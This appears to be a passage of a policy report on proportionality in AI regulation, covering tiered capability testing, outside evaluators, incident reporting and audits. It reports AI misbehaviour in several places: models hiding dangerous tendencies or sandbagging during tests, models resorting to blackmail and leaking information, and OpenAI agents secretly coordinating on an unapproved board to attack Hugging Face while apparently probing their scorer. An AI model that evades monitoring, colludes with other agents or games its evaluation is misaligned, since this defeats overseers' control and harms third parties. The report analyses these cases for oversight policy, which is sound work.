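The reduction in burden depends on how often the first test is enough. With the invented scores, running A and then C only when needed has an average burden of 1 + 10 × (1 − p), where p is the share of models for which A is enough. Going straight to C has a burden of 10, so staging reduces the burden if A is enough for more than one model in ten. That is likely across all AI models but less likely in the systemic-risk tier, which is supposed to contain the most capable ones. A model that needed all three tests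 in turn would have a total burden of 15.

### The cyber case, step by step

The paper's example is the criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Mougan and colleagues compare three published methods for testing this:

| Method | What the model has to do | Information | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Find and exploit flaws that the testers inserted, with the relevant section of code supplied | Failure is informative; success is only a weak sign of danger | Low: self-contained and cheap to run |
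| BountyBench | Carry out a range of tasks from different parts of an attack, in conditions close to those of security experts | Shows how and where a model fails | Higher: testers must set up several systems |
| CyberGym | Find and exploit flaws from start to finish, across a larger and more varied collection | Realistic, with stronger statistics | Apparently the highest |

All three pass the suitability step. None covers every kind of cyberattack (they leave out codebreaking, for example), but a test only has to be informative about the scenario in question. Mougan and colleagues say it is arguably enough that the methods are realistic and specific, and that no early evidence suggests they lack sensitivity or rigour. This standard is generous because it treats a lack of known defects as reassurance about a fairly new test.

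The necessity step also eliminates none of the three methods. Each can be run in different ways, for instance with more or fewer tasks, and each offers some level of information that the other two can't match at lower burden. The choice is therefore made at the balancing step. Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and move to BountyBench or CyberGym if it saw signs of higher risk. They don't specify the signs or a score that would trigger the move, because they think this depends on the evidence about a particular model.

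### Where the scheme breaks down

The invented scores obscure the main difficulty, which is that there is no agreed measure of informational value. CyberGym covers more flaws and BountyBench covers more kinds of task, and there is no standard way to decide which matters more. Small errors in the scores would also change the outcome. If test D's true information score were 7 instead of 5, it would belong on the frontier between B and C. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask researchers to publish comparisons of how effective and burdensome their tests are. Until they do, a company that prefers a less burdensome test can choose the measure on which that test looks best.

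Saturation weakens the first stage in particular. A screening test is useful mainly when a model fails it. Strong models pass the easy tests, which then cannot rule out the risk, so the evaluators must run the next test anyway. A company could use a harder screening test, but failure on it is less reassuring, because a model that can't complete a whole attack may still be very useful to a criminal who can do the missing steps.

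Failure to find a dangerous tendency also means little if a model behaves differently when tested. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that hides such a tendency during a test produces the same results as one that doesn't have it. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a capability is present, but not that a hidden objective is absent. As evidence that the problem is practical, they cite research in which models from several companies distinguished tests from real use, and resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with instructions.

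Tiered testing is poorly suited to dealing with sandbagging, because the precautions against it are in Appendix 3, which lighter-touch evaluations don't have to follow. A company may therefore be most reassured by a low score at the stage where the Code requires it to do the least to check that the score reflects the model's real abilities.

Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is to examine the inside of the model. They cite work in which simple detectors, trained on a model's internal signals, caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Such detectors would be less useful if deception were rare. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, a detector that caught 95 percent would flag 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones in every 100,000. Outside evaluators also seldom get the access these detectors need. Seth and Sankarapu concede that methods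 for examining a model's internals are not yet mature enough to replace behavioural tests, and they think those tests are often adequate for narrower questions such as demographic bias.

Weighing burden against the provider's size creates a different problem. Suppose test C would occupy one team at a large company for two weeks and most of the engineers at a 60-person firm for a month. A regulator might reasonably require C from the large company and only B from the small one, even if their models were identical. The public would then know less about the small firm's model, even though it would be just as dangerous.

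Mougan and colleagues limit this effect by also asking how far a provider caused its own constraints. A firm that announces a release date and leaves three days for testing presumably gets no credit for being short of time. The Code is stricter, because it lets small firms shorten their reports but Appendix 3 sets no lower standard for their tests. Instead, they may ask the AI Office for support. This seems better, since it eases the burden on small firms without losing information, although the AI Office doesn't have to help.

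### When a company can skip outside evaluators

With two exemptions, Appendix 3 requires adequately qualified independent evaluators to test the model in addition to the company's own staff. The evaluators must know the risk and how to test for it, protect information properly, and have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company.

The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, a condition that also spares companies some reporting. It applies to each risk separately. If a company trains a cheaper version of an earlier model on more programming material, the new model might count as similarly safe for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. The company would then need outsiders only for the cyber tests. The comparison can rest on quick benchmarks, but the company has to run them to the Appendix 3 standard and allow a wide enough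 safety margin for measurement error. If the reference model later loses its status, for example because of an incident, the company has six months to find another or complete the tests it skipped.

The second exemption applies if a company can't find qualified evaluators. It must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any it identified. It must also account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in the Model Report how it met these conditions. Without this exemption, a shortage of evaluators could block a release, but the exemption also means that a company benefits when the shortage continues.

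If an exempted model could serve as the reference for the next one, small gains could add up without outside testing. Suppose a fully tested model scores 40 percent on a hacking benchmark, and each successor scores two points more than the one before. If two points count as negligible, the fifth successor could be released with a score of 50 percent without any outsider having tested it.

The Code seems to prevent this under the first exemption, though not explicitly. A reference model released after the Code's publication must have completed the full assessment, including outside evaluation. If a reference model loses its status, the newer model must then complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment. This wording implies that a similarly safe model hasn't completed the full assessment and so can't be a reference itself. A company could reply that its model completed everything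 the Code required of it, but this fits the wording less well. On the better reading, all five successors must be compared with the original, and the exemption ends when the difference becomes material.

The second exemption leaves a wider gap in outside testing. If a developer releases a model without outside evaluation because no evaluators were available, the Code doesn't describe the model's assessment as incomplete. That model may therefore qualify as a reference, and a similar successor could then use the first exemption. Two generations of models could reach the market without independent testing before release.

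The concession for reference models released before July 2025 is another way around the testing requirements, but it should matter less over time because it applies only to new models that are no more dangerous than those older ones.

### The case for voluntary outside testing

Companies argued against compulsory outside evaluation while independent experts were drafting the Code. According to an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2026), Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the economy ministry a statement titled *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* in April 2025. The statement makes a legal argument and a practical one.

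The legal argument against compulsory external testing is that the AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models but lets them choose internal or external testing, as a recital confirms. The practical argument is that the science is young, few outsiders can assess these risks, and no proven criteria distinguish good external tests from bad ones, so compulsory external testing would use up limited safety resources for little benefit. Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage outside testing before release only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the provider lacked enough in-house expertise, and qualified evaluators were available. It also opposed an emphasis on deep access to models and suggested alternatives such as paying people who report flaws.

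The final Code keeps outside evaluation as the default, but its two exemptions resemble Microsoft's first and third conditions. It has no exemption for companies with enough expertise of their own. That is sensible, because even excellent in-house testers have a conflict of interest when they work for an organisation that wants to release the model.

Civil society groups had pushed the other way. Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025) lists compulsory testing by qualified, independent third parties as the aim of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the third draft had weakened the safeguards overall but welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from outside assessment.

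### How much outsiders should see

An outside test may still reveal little if the evaluators get limited access. The Code requires "adequate" access, time and information without defining them precisely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | When it might suit |
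|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: ask questions and read the answers and reasoning, including with safety filters switched off | Basic, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | Minor updates or low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also train the model further and see the probabilities it assigns to possible words | More detail on settings and on the company's own tests | Large increases in ability |
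| AL3 | White-box: also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Full internal test reports and details of the training data | Very large increases, or when the release decision depends on the results |

Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, in which a dangerous ability exists but the tests miss it. With black-box access, evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on how well they choose those prompts. If evaluators can train the model further, they may bring out abilities that its safety training has hidden. If they can see word probabilities, they need fewer attempts to get a reliable result. Deeper access can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators have more context and can rerun tests that gave surprising results.

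Time also limits testing. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the Code's 20 business days. In one to three weeks, evaluators using existing tools can usually find only obvious problems, and they rarely have time to design tests for a particular model or repeat tests that failed.

Companies have reasonable security concerns. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can keep the model on their own servers, set accounts to expire, require non-disclosure agreements or bring evaluators on site. These measures deal fairly well with the risks at AL2. The case for AL3 is weaker for now, since outside evaluators hadn't yet tried white-box testing on a closed model. Security is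 also a poor reason for giving outsiders a week instead of a month, because the extra time mainly takes up staff hours and delays the release.

Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum under the Code because it matches current best practice, but this may be too lenient. The Code defines best practice as what providers themselves accept as best, and it generally expects them to go beyond that to the state of the art. AL2 therefore looks like the more natural default for a model with new and serious abilities.

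After release, a company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to that version's written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not sue them for good-faith testing, and it normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days. Models that are similarly safe or safer are exempt from these duties too, so the exemption lifts the requirement for outside checks both before and after release.

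### Precaution and the state of the art

The Code limits how far a company can use proportionality to justify weaker tests. One of its recitals states that appropriate measures will often have to meet at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. The rules on model evaluations in the full assessment require state-of-the-art methods outright, so if research produces a much better test, a company can't keep using the old one just because it is cheaper.

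Another recital endorses the precautionary principle, which Mougan and colleagues also invoke, for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. Under this principle, a missing or inconclusive result is a reason to test further, which reduces any advantage a company might gain from cursory testing.

The two texts set different standards for when testing can stop. Mougan and colleagues would let evaluators stop if a model's failure on a simple task makes real-world success unlikely, while the recital's standard is conclusive evidence. For a model near the frontier, a simple test could easily meet the first standard but not the second. The company initially decides whether to stop, but it must record its reasons for choosing a method and give them to the AI Office on request.

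## Incident reports and outside audits

Tests before release will miss some dangers, so lawmakers also require developers to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Illinois adds a yearly outside audit for the largest developers. The developer privately decides whether an event counts as an incident and whether the company belongs in the tier that needs an auditor, so both duties depend on its own judgment.

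### Who must report what, and when

The EU deadlines come from *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and the New York deadlines from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Law or code | Who must report | Event | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, EU | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Serious incident | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
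| SB 53, California | All frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, New York (from 2027) | All frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315, Illinois (from 2027) | All frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |

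In all three states, developers have 24 hours to notify a suitable authority, such as the police, of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Incident reporting in Illinois probably begins in January 2027, when the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect. A table in the National Law Review (2026) gives January 2028, but the act sets that date for the safety framework and the audit, and gives none for incident reports.

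The Code sets reporting deadlines by severity. A company has two days to report a disrupted power grid and ten to report a death, probably because a grid failure may still be spreading, while it can take time to connect a death with a model. The deadline runs from when the company reasonably suspects its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report covers the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved and the safeguards that failed. Signatories must also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and research, and record related patterns such as near misses.

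The American states use severity mainly to decide whether there is anything to report. California's definition, in AGORA's copy of the statute, covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
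- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit it.

Illinois uses the same four categories in nearly the same words, and New York's are very similar.

The injury requirement excludes some alarming events. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model and used them secretly, the developer would not have to report the theft in California until someone was hurt. The Code gives theft of the weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day reporting deadline.

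The requirement also weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a developer loses control of a model that is about to hurt people, the loss of control does not count as one until someone is hurt. Until then, the developer would have to rely on the deception clause or report voluntarily.

A narrow definition of a reportable incident could keep minor reports from hiding important ones, since the Office of Emergency Services must review every report that a developer sends. But few companies have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so even a much broader definition would probably produce a manageable number of reports. A narrow definition also makes it easier to treat small and large frontier developers alike, since even a small firm can report a disaster. They are still not treated entirely alike, because the penalties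 in all three states apply only to large frontier developers.

In California, an incident report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to. New York's new office can write rules that require more information after an incident.

A federal law could eventually replace these reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal standard for incident reporting that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates state law. Illinois will accept a federal regime only if it also requires independent audits.

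### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers, during a test of their hacking ability. In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and files on a board OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Official inquiries followed.

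As far as is publicly known, the break-in injured nobody. That settles most of the Californian definition:

| Clause | How the break-in compares | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a frontier model's weights | No known death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is the right kind of event, but no known harm approached 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage | No |
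| Loss of control | The agents attacked a real company, but with no known death or injury | No |
| Deception of the developer | The agents communicated outside the approved setup | Arguable |

Lost equity value, such as from a fall in a company's share price, does not count toward the bill's billion-dollar damage threshold, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis.

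The deception clause is the only one that could apply, and each part of it is open to dispute. Agents can get round a barrier without deceiving anyone, although an unsanctioned message board is hard to reconcile with honest behaviour. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, which would help a company deny deception. The exception for tests should not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, not their tendency to deceive. A company might still argue that a test which invites attacks will naturally elicit evasion. The last part, a materially higher catastrophic risk, looks easiest to satisfy, because hundreds of agents had cooperated in attacking a real company.

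A cautious developer would therefore report the event, but one that read the clause narrowly could file nothing without clearly breaking the law. The statute also does not require a developer to record why it decided that an event was not an incident.

The Illinois definition leads to the same result, because it has the same four clauses. The EU Code is more demanding, because it names cyberattacks as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach and doesn't make injury a condition of the five-day deadline. The company's best counterargument comes from the AI Act, whose definition of a serious incident requires death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A break-in that caused none of these might not qualify. But if the agents had reached personal data,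 the company would have trouble arguing that no fundamental right was affected.

If all these rules had applied and the deadlines had run from 20 July, the first report would have been due on 23 July in New York and Illinois, on 25 July in the EU and on 4 August in California. The EU deadline could have come earlier, depending on when OpenAI first had reason to suspect its agents.

Australia had no tiered reporting duty when OpenAI gave it late notice about access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Without a deadline or a designated recipient, a company can largely decide when to give such notice. A law like California's might not have changed this, because access to a website rarely injures anyone. A duty like the EU's, which has a separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches, would have been more likely to cover the incident.

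### The yearly audit in Illinois

Incident reports to a regulator cover only failures that the developer has noticed and chosen to classify as reportable, whereas an audit could find problems the developer has missed or kept quiet. California's SB 53 requires no audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's remark that the law "does a little, not enough."

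Illinois is the first state to require audits. Large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to check their compliance with Section 10 of the act, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. Section 10 sets the duties on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries on internal use and truthful statements about risk.

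The act sets conditions for both sides:

- *Independence.* Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result.
- *Expertise.* The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that hires specialists could qualify.
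- *Access.* The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor reads them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

The auditor's report describes whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Under the act, the agency and the Attorney General get a redacted version even when they ask for access, although the National Law Review's article describes the state as receiving the full report. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation, according to a second National Law Review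 article.

The auditor has no mandate to judge a company's thresholds, because the act, like California's, leaves them to the company. Suppose that, under a company's framework, a model counts as dangerous once it completes 90 percent of a set of hacking exercises, and a new model completes 85 percent. The auditor can check that the company ran the exercises, recorded the score correctly and followed its procedure, but cannot find that the threshold should have been 60 percent.

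The ban on false statements gives the auditor more to check. If the company's transparency report calls the model's hacking ability modest, the auditor can compare that claim with the unredacted test results. Outside readers cannot do this, so it may be the most useful part of the audit.

The audit does not cover Section 15, which contains the incident reporting duty. An auditor could still come across an unreported event, because the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor checking whether staff followed that part will probably ask to see the cases they considered.

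### How deep an audit should go

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious plan, in which auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against regulations and the industry's best practices. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because risks can arise before any customer has access. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have a professional interest in more outside scrutiny. The contributors also include Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who had earlier proposed regulating companies instead of models.

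Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, on four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of current practice; auditors rely more on what the company tells them | Starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More access to confidential information, less reliance on company statements, and a broader view of company-level risks | Near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art |
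| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Like AAL-2, the Illinois audit lets the auditor read confidential material instead of relying on what the company publishes. Its scope is narrower, because the auditor mostly measures the company against a framework the company wrote.

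The two also differ on timing and independence. A yearly audit can be out of date within weeks if the developer changes its model, so Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after a major release or serious incident. They would also require cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A separate body would supervise the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the auditors of listed American companies. Illinois has none of these safeguards. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest in its report, but a developer that dislikes one year's findings can hire a different auditor the next.

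The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary accord. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce it, so its value depends on what the companies ask their auditors to examine and how much of the results they publish. It has no tiers and covers every company that signed, however capable its models are.

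### Who checks the company that needs no auditor

When only the top tier must be audited, a developer's own judgment of its tier determines whether it hires an auditor. Suppose a company with 900 million dollars in revenue uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and 2 × 10^25 for later reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, which makes the company a large frontier developer. If it wrongly leaves out the reinforcement learning, it considers itself below the threshold and hires no auditor. The Illinois disclosure statement would not expose the mistake, because only large frontier developers have to file one. New York City's hiring law has the same weakness, since only employers who believe it covers their software buy a bias audit.

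Revenue is the easier half of the test to verify because it appears in companies' accounts and tax returns, while training compute does not. The EU would probably have a compute figure for this model, as its duty to notify begins at 10^25 operations, but the Illinois act gives the state no access to the AI Office's files.

Once a company is in the tier, audits help with how it classifies changes to its models. A developer must issue a new transparency report when it substantially modifies a frontier model, and its framework must explain how it decides which modifications are substantial. An auditor can check whether the company passed off a major upgrade as a minor one.

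The most direct remedy would be to require every developer that trains a model with more than, say, 10^25 operations to file a signed estimate of its compute, even if the company falls below the line. The state could compare a few of these estimates each year with cloud bills or chip purchases. This would cost the companies very little. Brundage and colleagues' approach would reach further, because it defines frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. That would catch a capable model trained with relatively little compute but, like the test-based tier that Google proposed in 2023, it could classify a model only after training.

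### Which employees the law protects

Until such a check exists, a company's employees are the people most likely to know that it has misclassified itself or kept an incident quiet. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. It also bans contracts that prevent such reports. But the term covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents."

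Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics of the industry had sought. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill supports the point about eligibility, as it describes protections for "employees" who disclose critical risks, without restricting them to employees who work on risk.

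"Illusion" is too strong, however, for the employees who do qualify. A covered employee who sues need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Courts can order a company to stop retaliating during the case and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses.

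Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly preserves for reports that a company has violated the act. An engineer who calculated that a model's training compute passed 10^26 operations would therefore have some protection if she reported that the company was ignoring the law. She would have less protection if she reported a danger that broke no rule. This matters because SB 53 lets companies write their own safety frameworks, so a company can take serious risks without breaking any rule.

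Protection also depends on who receives the report. California protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' own incident reports. Illinois uses the same definition of a covered employee, but the text its Senate passed, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, adds the state's emergency management agency to the list.

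New York's original bill had no whistleblower protections, according to the law firm Covington's Inside Global Tech blog. Wiley Rein's summary of the final act mentions none either, so employees there would probably depend on the state's general labour law. The EU Code protects whistleblowers more broadly. Signatories must tell their workers about the whistleblower policy every year and may not retaliate against anyone, whatever their job, who reports systemic risks to the authorities in good faith.

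## The arguments over whether proportionality weakens accountability

Critics of proportionality think much of AI regulation lets each company decide what its own duty amounts to. In Illinois, for example, an auditor will check a developer against a safety framework that the developer wrote. Defenders answer that a regulator with few staff can enforce heavy duties on a few companies but not on all of them. Many companies and trade associations complain instead that the rules still burden firms whose products pose little risk.

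### Duties that the company defines

Under a March 2025 draft of the EU Code, companies would check for some risks, including risks to fundamental rights, only if they could reasonably foresee them. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, quotes Dinah van der Geest of the human rights organisation Article 19 on what "foreseeable" means: "It will be left up to the model providers to decide."

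Even an honest developer with a launch date to meet has an incentive to believe that its tests are sufficient, and the AI Office mostly sees the evidence that the developer chose to collect.

Vague wording also makes it harder to hold a company accountable after something goes wrong. To punish a company for testing too little, an authority must show that it did less than an "appropriate" amount. The company will produce experts who disagree, and a court may hesitate to impose a fine under a rule that didn't make clear what was required.

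Open wording has worked elsewhere, though. British law has required employers since 1974 to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", which is no more precise than "appropriate". But an employer on trial has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, which makes prosecution much easier. Inspectors can also point to what competent firms in the industry already do. The AI Act partly provides this second feature, since providers of high-risk systems must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. California's SB 53 has neither feature. It requires large developers to describe how they use outside standards but not to meet any.

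### Can a law grade rights by risk?

Some legal scholars object to the very idea of risk tiers. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) traces this criticism to Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who in 2021 questioned the Commission's decision to model the Act on product safety law. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt took it further in 2024, arguing that the Act confuses trustworthy AI with AI whose risks somebody has judged acceptable.

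Risk is averaged over many people, but each person holds rights individually, so a risk assessment can understate a breach of rights. Discrimination is the clearest example. If hiring software rejects one woman in a thousand because of her sex, assessors might rate the problem as small, yet the software has breached that woman's right as completely as if it had rejected every woman who applied.

But EU law weighs rights too, using the proportionality test. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law may limit most rights only if the limit is necessary and proportionate. In 2014 the Court of Justice applied this test to strike down a directive that made telecoms companies store records of everyone's communications. In that case, proportionality protected individuals against a measure that governments wanted.

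The two settings differ in who does the weighing. In the 2014 case, lawmakers had to justify the interference in open court after people affected by it had complained. Under the AI Act, a provider decides in private that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a rejected applicant may never learn that it did so. The rights objection is strongest when it is aimed at this private weighing, and in that form it doesn't depend on the claim that rights can never be balanced.

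### Simplification as a second chance to lobby

The same critics also worry that companies can keep contesting a rule after it becomes law. If a rule is legitimate only when no lighter one would do, companies can reopen that question whenever lawmakers review the rule, and those with the largest policy teams can do so most often. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) accused technology firms of using privileged access to weaken the Act during the final negotiations. The group made the same charge about the Code in 2025. In January 2026 it and LobbyControl described the Digital Omnibus as largely the result of industry lobbying, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* page on the dispute.

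The political setting favoured lighter rules. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) noted that the Code was meant to clarify the Act at a time when the Commission had made cutting red tape part of its AI strategy, following Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's economic weakness.

The Omnibus is mixed evidence, however. Simplification gave companies another chance to seek weaker duties, but did not guarantee that they would get them. Lawmakers postponed the main high-risk duties by 16 months, a large concession, but they also rejected the Commission's proposal to abolish registration for exempted systems and added a new prohibition.

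### Fewer companies, closer supervision

Supporters of proportionality start from the regulator's limited time. Suppose a careful review of one Model Report takes two officials four weeks, or eight person-weeks. Reviewing 30 models would take 240 person-weeks, which five or six people could cover in a year. Reviewing 200 would take 1,600 person-weeks, or about 36 people, not counting time spent reading updates or investigating incidents. The review time is invented, but the numbers of models are close to the 2025 estimates for the EU's two compute thresholds.

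Staffing is a constraint on regulators. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, urged the AI Office to hire more technical experts and pointed to the 250 employees of the UK AI Security Institute. Hiring more experts is compatible with risk tiers, since a larger office would still have to choose what to read first.

Uniform duties can also produce unnecessary paperwork. Microsoft argued in February 2025 that reporting every six months on whether its safety framework was adequate would take engineers and researchers away from safety work to write redundant documents. Microsoft had an interest in writing fewer reports. Still, a report that repeats the last one takes up the company's time and the regulator's, and the burden is greater for a small firm than for Microsoft.

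Teichmann proposes four criteria for dividing duties among parties: control over the system, ability to foresee harm, benefit, and capability. A model developer knows its training data and can test whether the model helps to write malware. A hospital that uses the model knows which doctors depend on it and whether anyone checks its answers. Each should adopt reasonable controls over what it can influence. Requiring both to document the training would be useless for the hospital, which never saw it.

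An authority can give "appropriate" some content by asking what the company controlled and what it could have foreseen. But the criteria, which also include the company's capability, can conflict. Teichmann reasons that a developer that releases its model's weights gives up control over how people use the model, so some of its duties should pass to whoever deploys it. But the developer had complete control over the decision to release. A 60-person firm releasing a dangerous open model has high control at that point but low capability, so what counts as appropriate depends on which criterion is given more weight.

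Finally, a company can ask the EU courts to annul a Commission decision that demands too much to pass the proportionality test. Officials who lose such a case get no information and will probably ask for less next time. This risk is lower with companies that signed the Code, since they agreed to its measures, and higher with a company such as Meta, which must show compliance in its own way and has more reason to dispute the AI Office's requests.

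The case for proportionality depends on the regulator using the time that lighter duties save. If the AI Office doesn't read the top tier's reports closely, most companies will have light duties and the stricter duties on the rest will go unchecked.

### The complaint that the rules still reach too far

Google made the third argument in a two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which it sent to the German finance ministry on 17 February 2025, according to the Bundestag lobbying register entry *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). Google warned of an unnecessary burden on sectors that develop or fine-tune models, such as car making, pharmaceuticals and banking, many of which already have product safety or approval regimes.

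European firms had similar complaints. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve digital associations called the third draft encouraging but "still insufficient" and its reporting duties too cumbersome. When the final text appeared, Susanne Dehmel of the German association Bitkom (2025) said its testing duties were very extensive but vaguely worded, and asked for much less bureaucracy. Google signed the Code. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said the final version came closer to Europe's economic goals but that the Act and Code still risked slowing AI in Europe, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

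Google's complaint about the documentation burden has become weaker for general-purpose models since the company made it. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exempt most fine-tuning from provider duties, so a bank that adapts someone else's model will seldom have to document anything under the rules for such models. The complaint is stronger for high-risk systems, where a forklift manufacturer may have to write dozens of documents about a modest AI component.

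The case for scaling duties by risk may become stronger for the highest-risk models. The Code's drafters assumed that few models would carry systemic risk. They wrote in the second draft that if this proved wrong, they might need a more detailed system of tiers, aimed at the models with the largest risks. The assumption will fail if the compute threshold stays where it is while more and more models pass it.

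Dehmel and van der Geest made similar objections to the Code's vague wording. Both wanted clear requirements, though Dehmel wanted fewer and van der Geest wanted more. The drafters had performance indicators that could have made the requirements clearer, but dropped them.

### What changed between drafts of the Code

Independent experts wrote three drafts and then the final text between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The European Commission published each draft for comment, and surveys on the first two each drew more than 300 responses. The table compares the main changes with what companies had requested.

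| Matter | Earlier draft | Final Code | What companies asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance indicators | Second draft: examples, with more indicators for severe risks | None | Google opposed prescribed indicators; Microsoft wanted streamlined ones |
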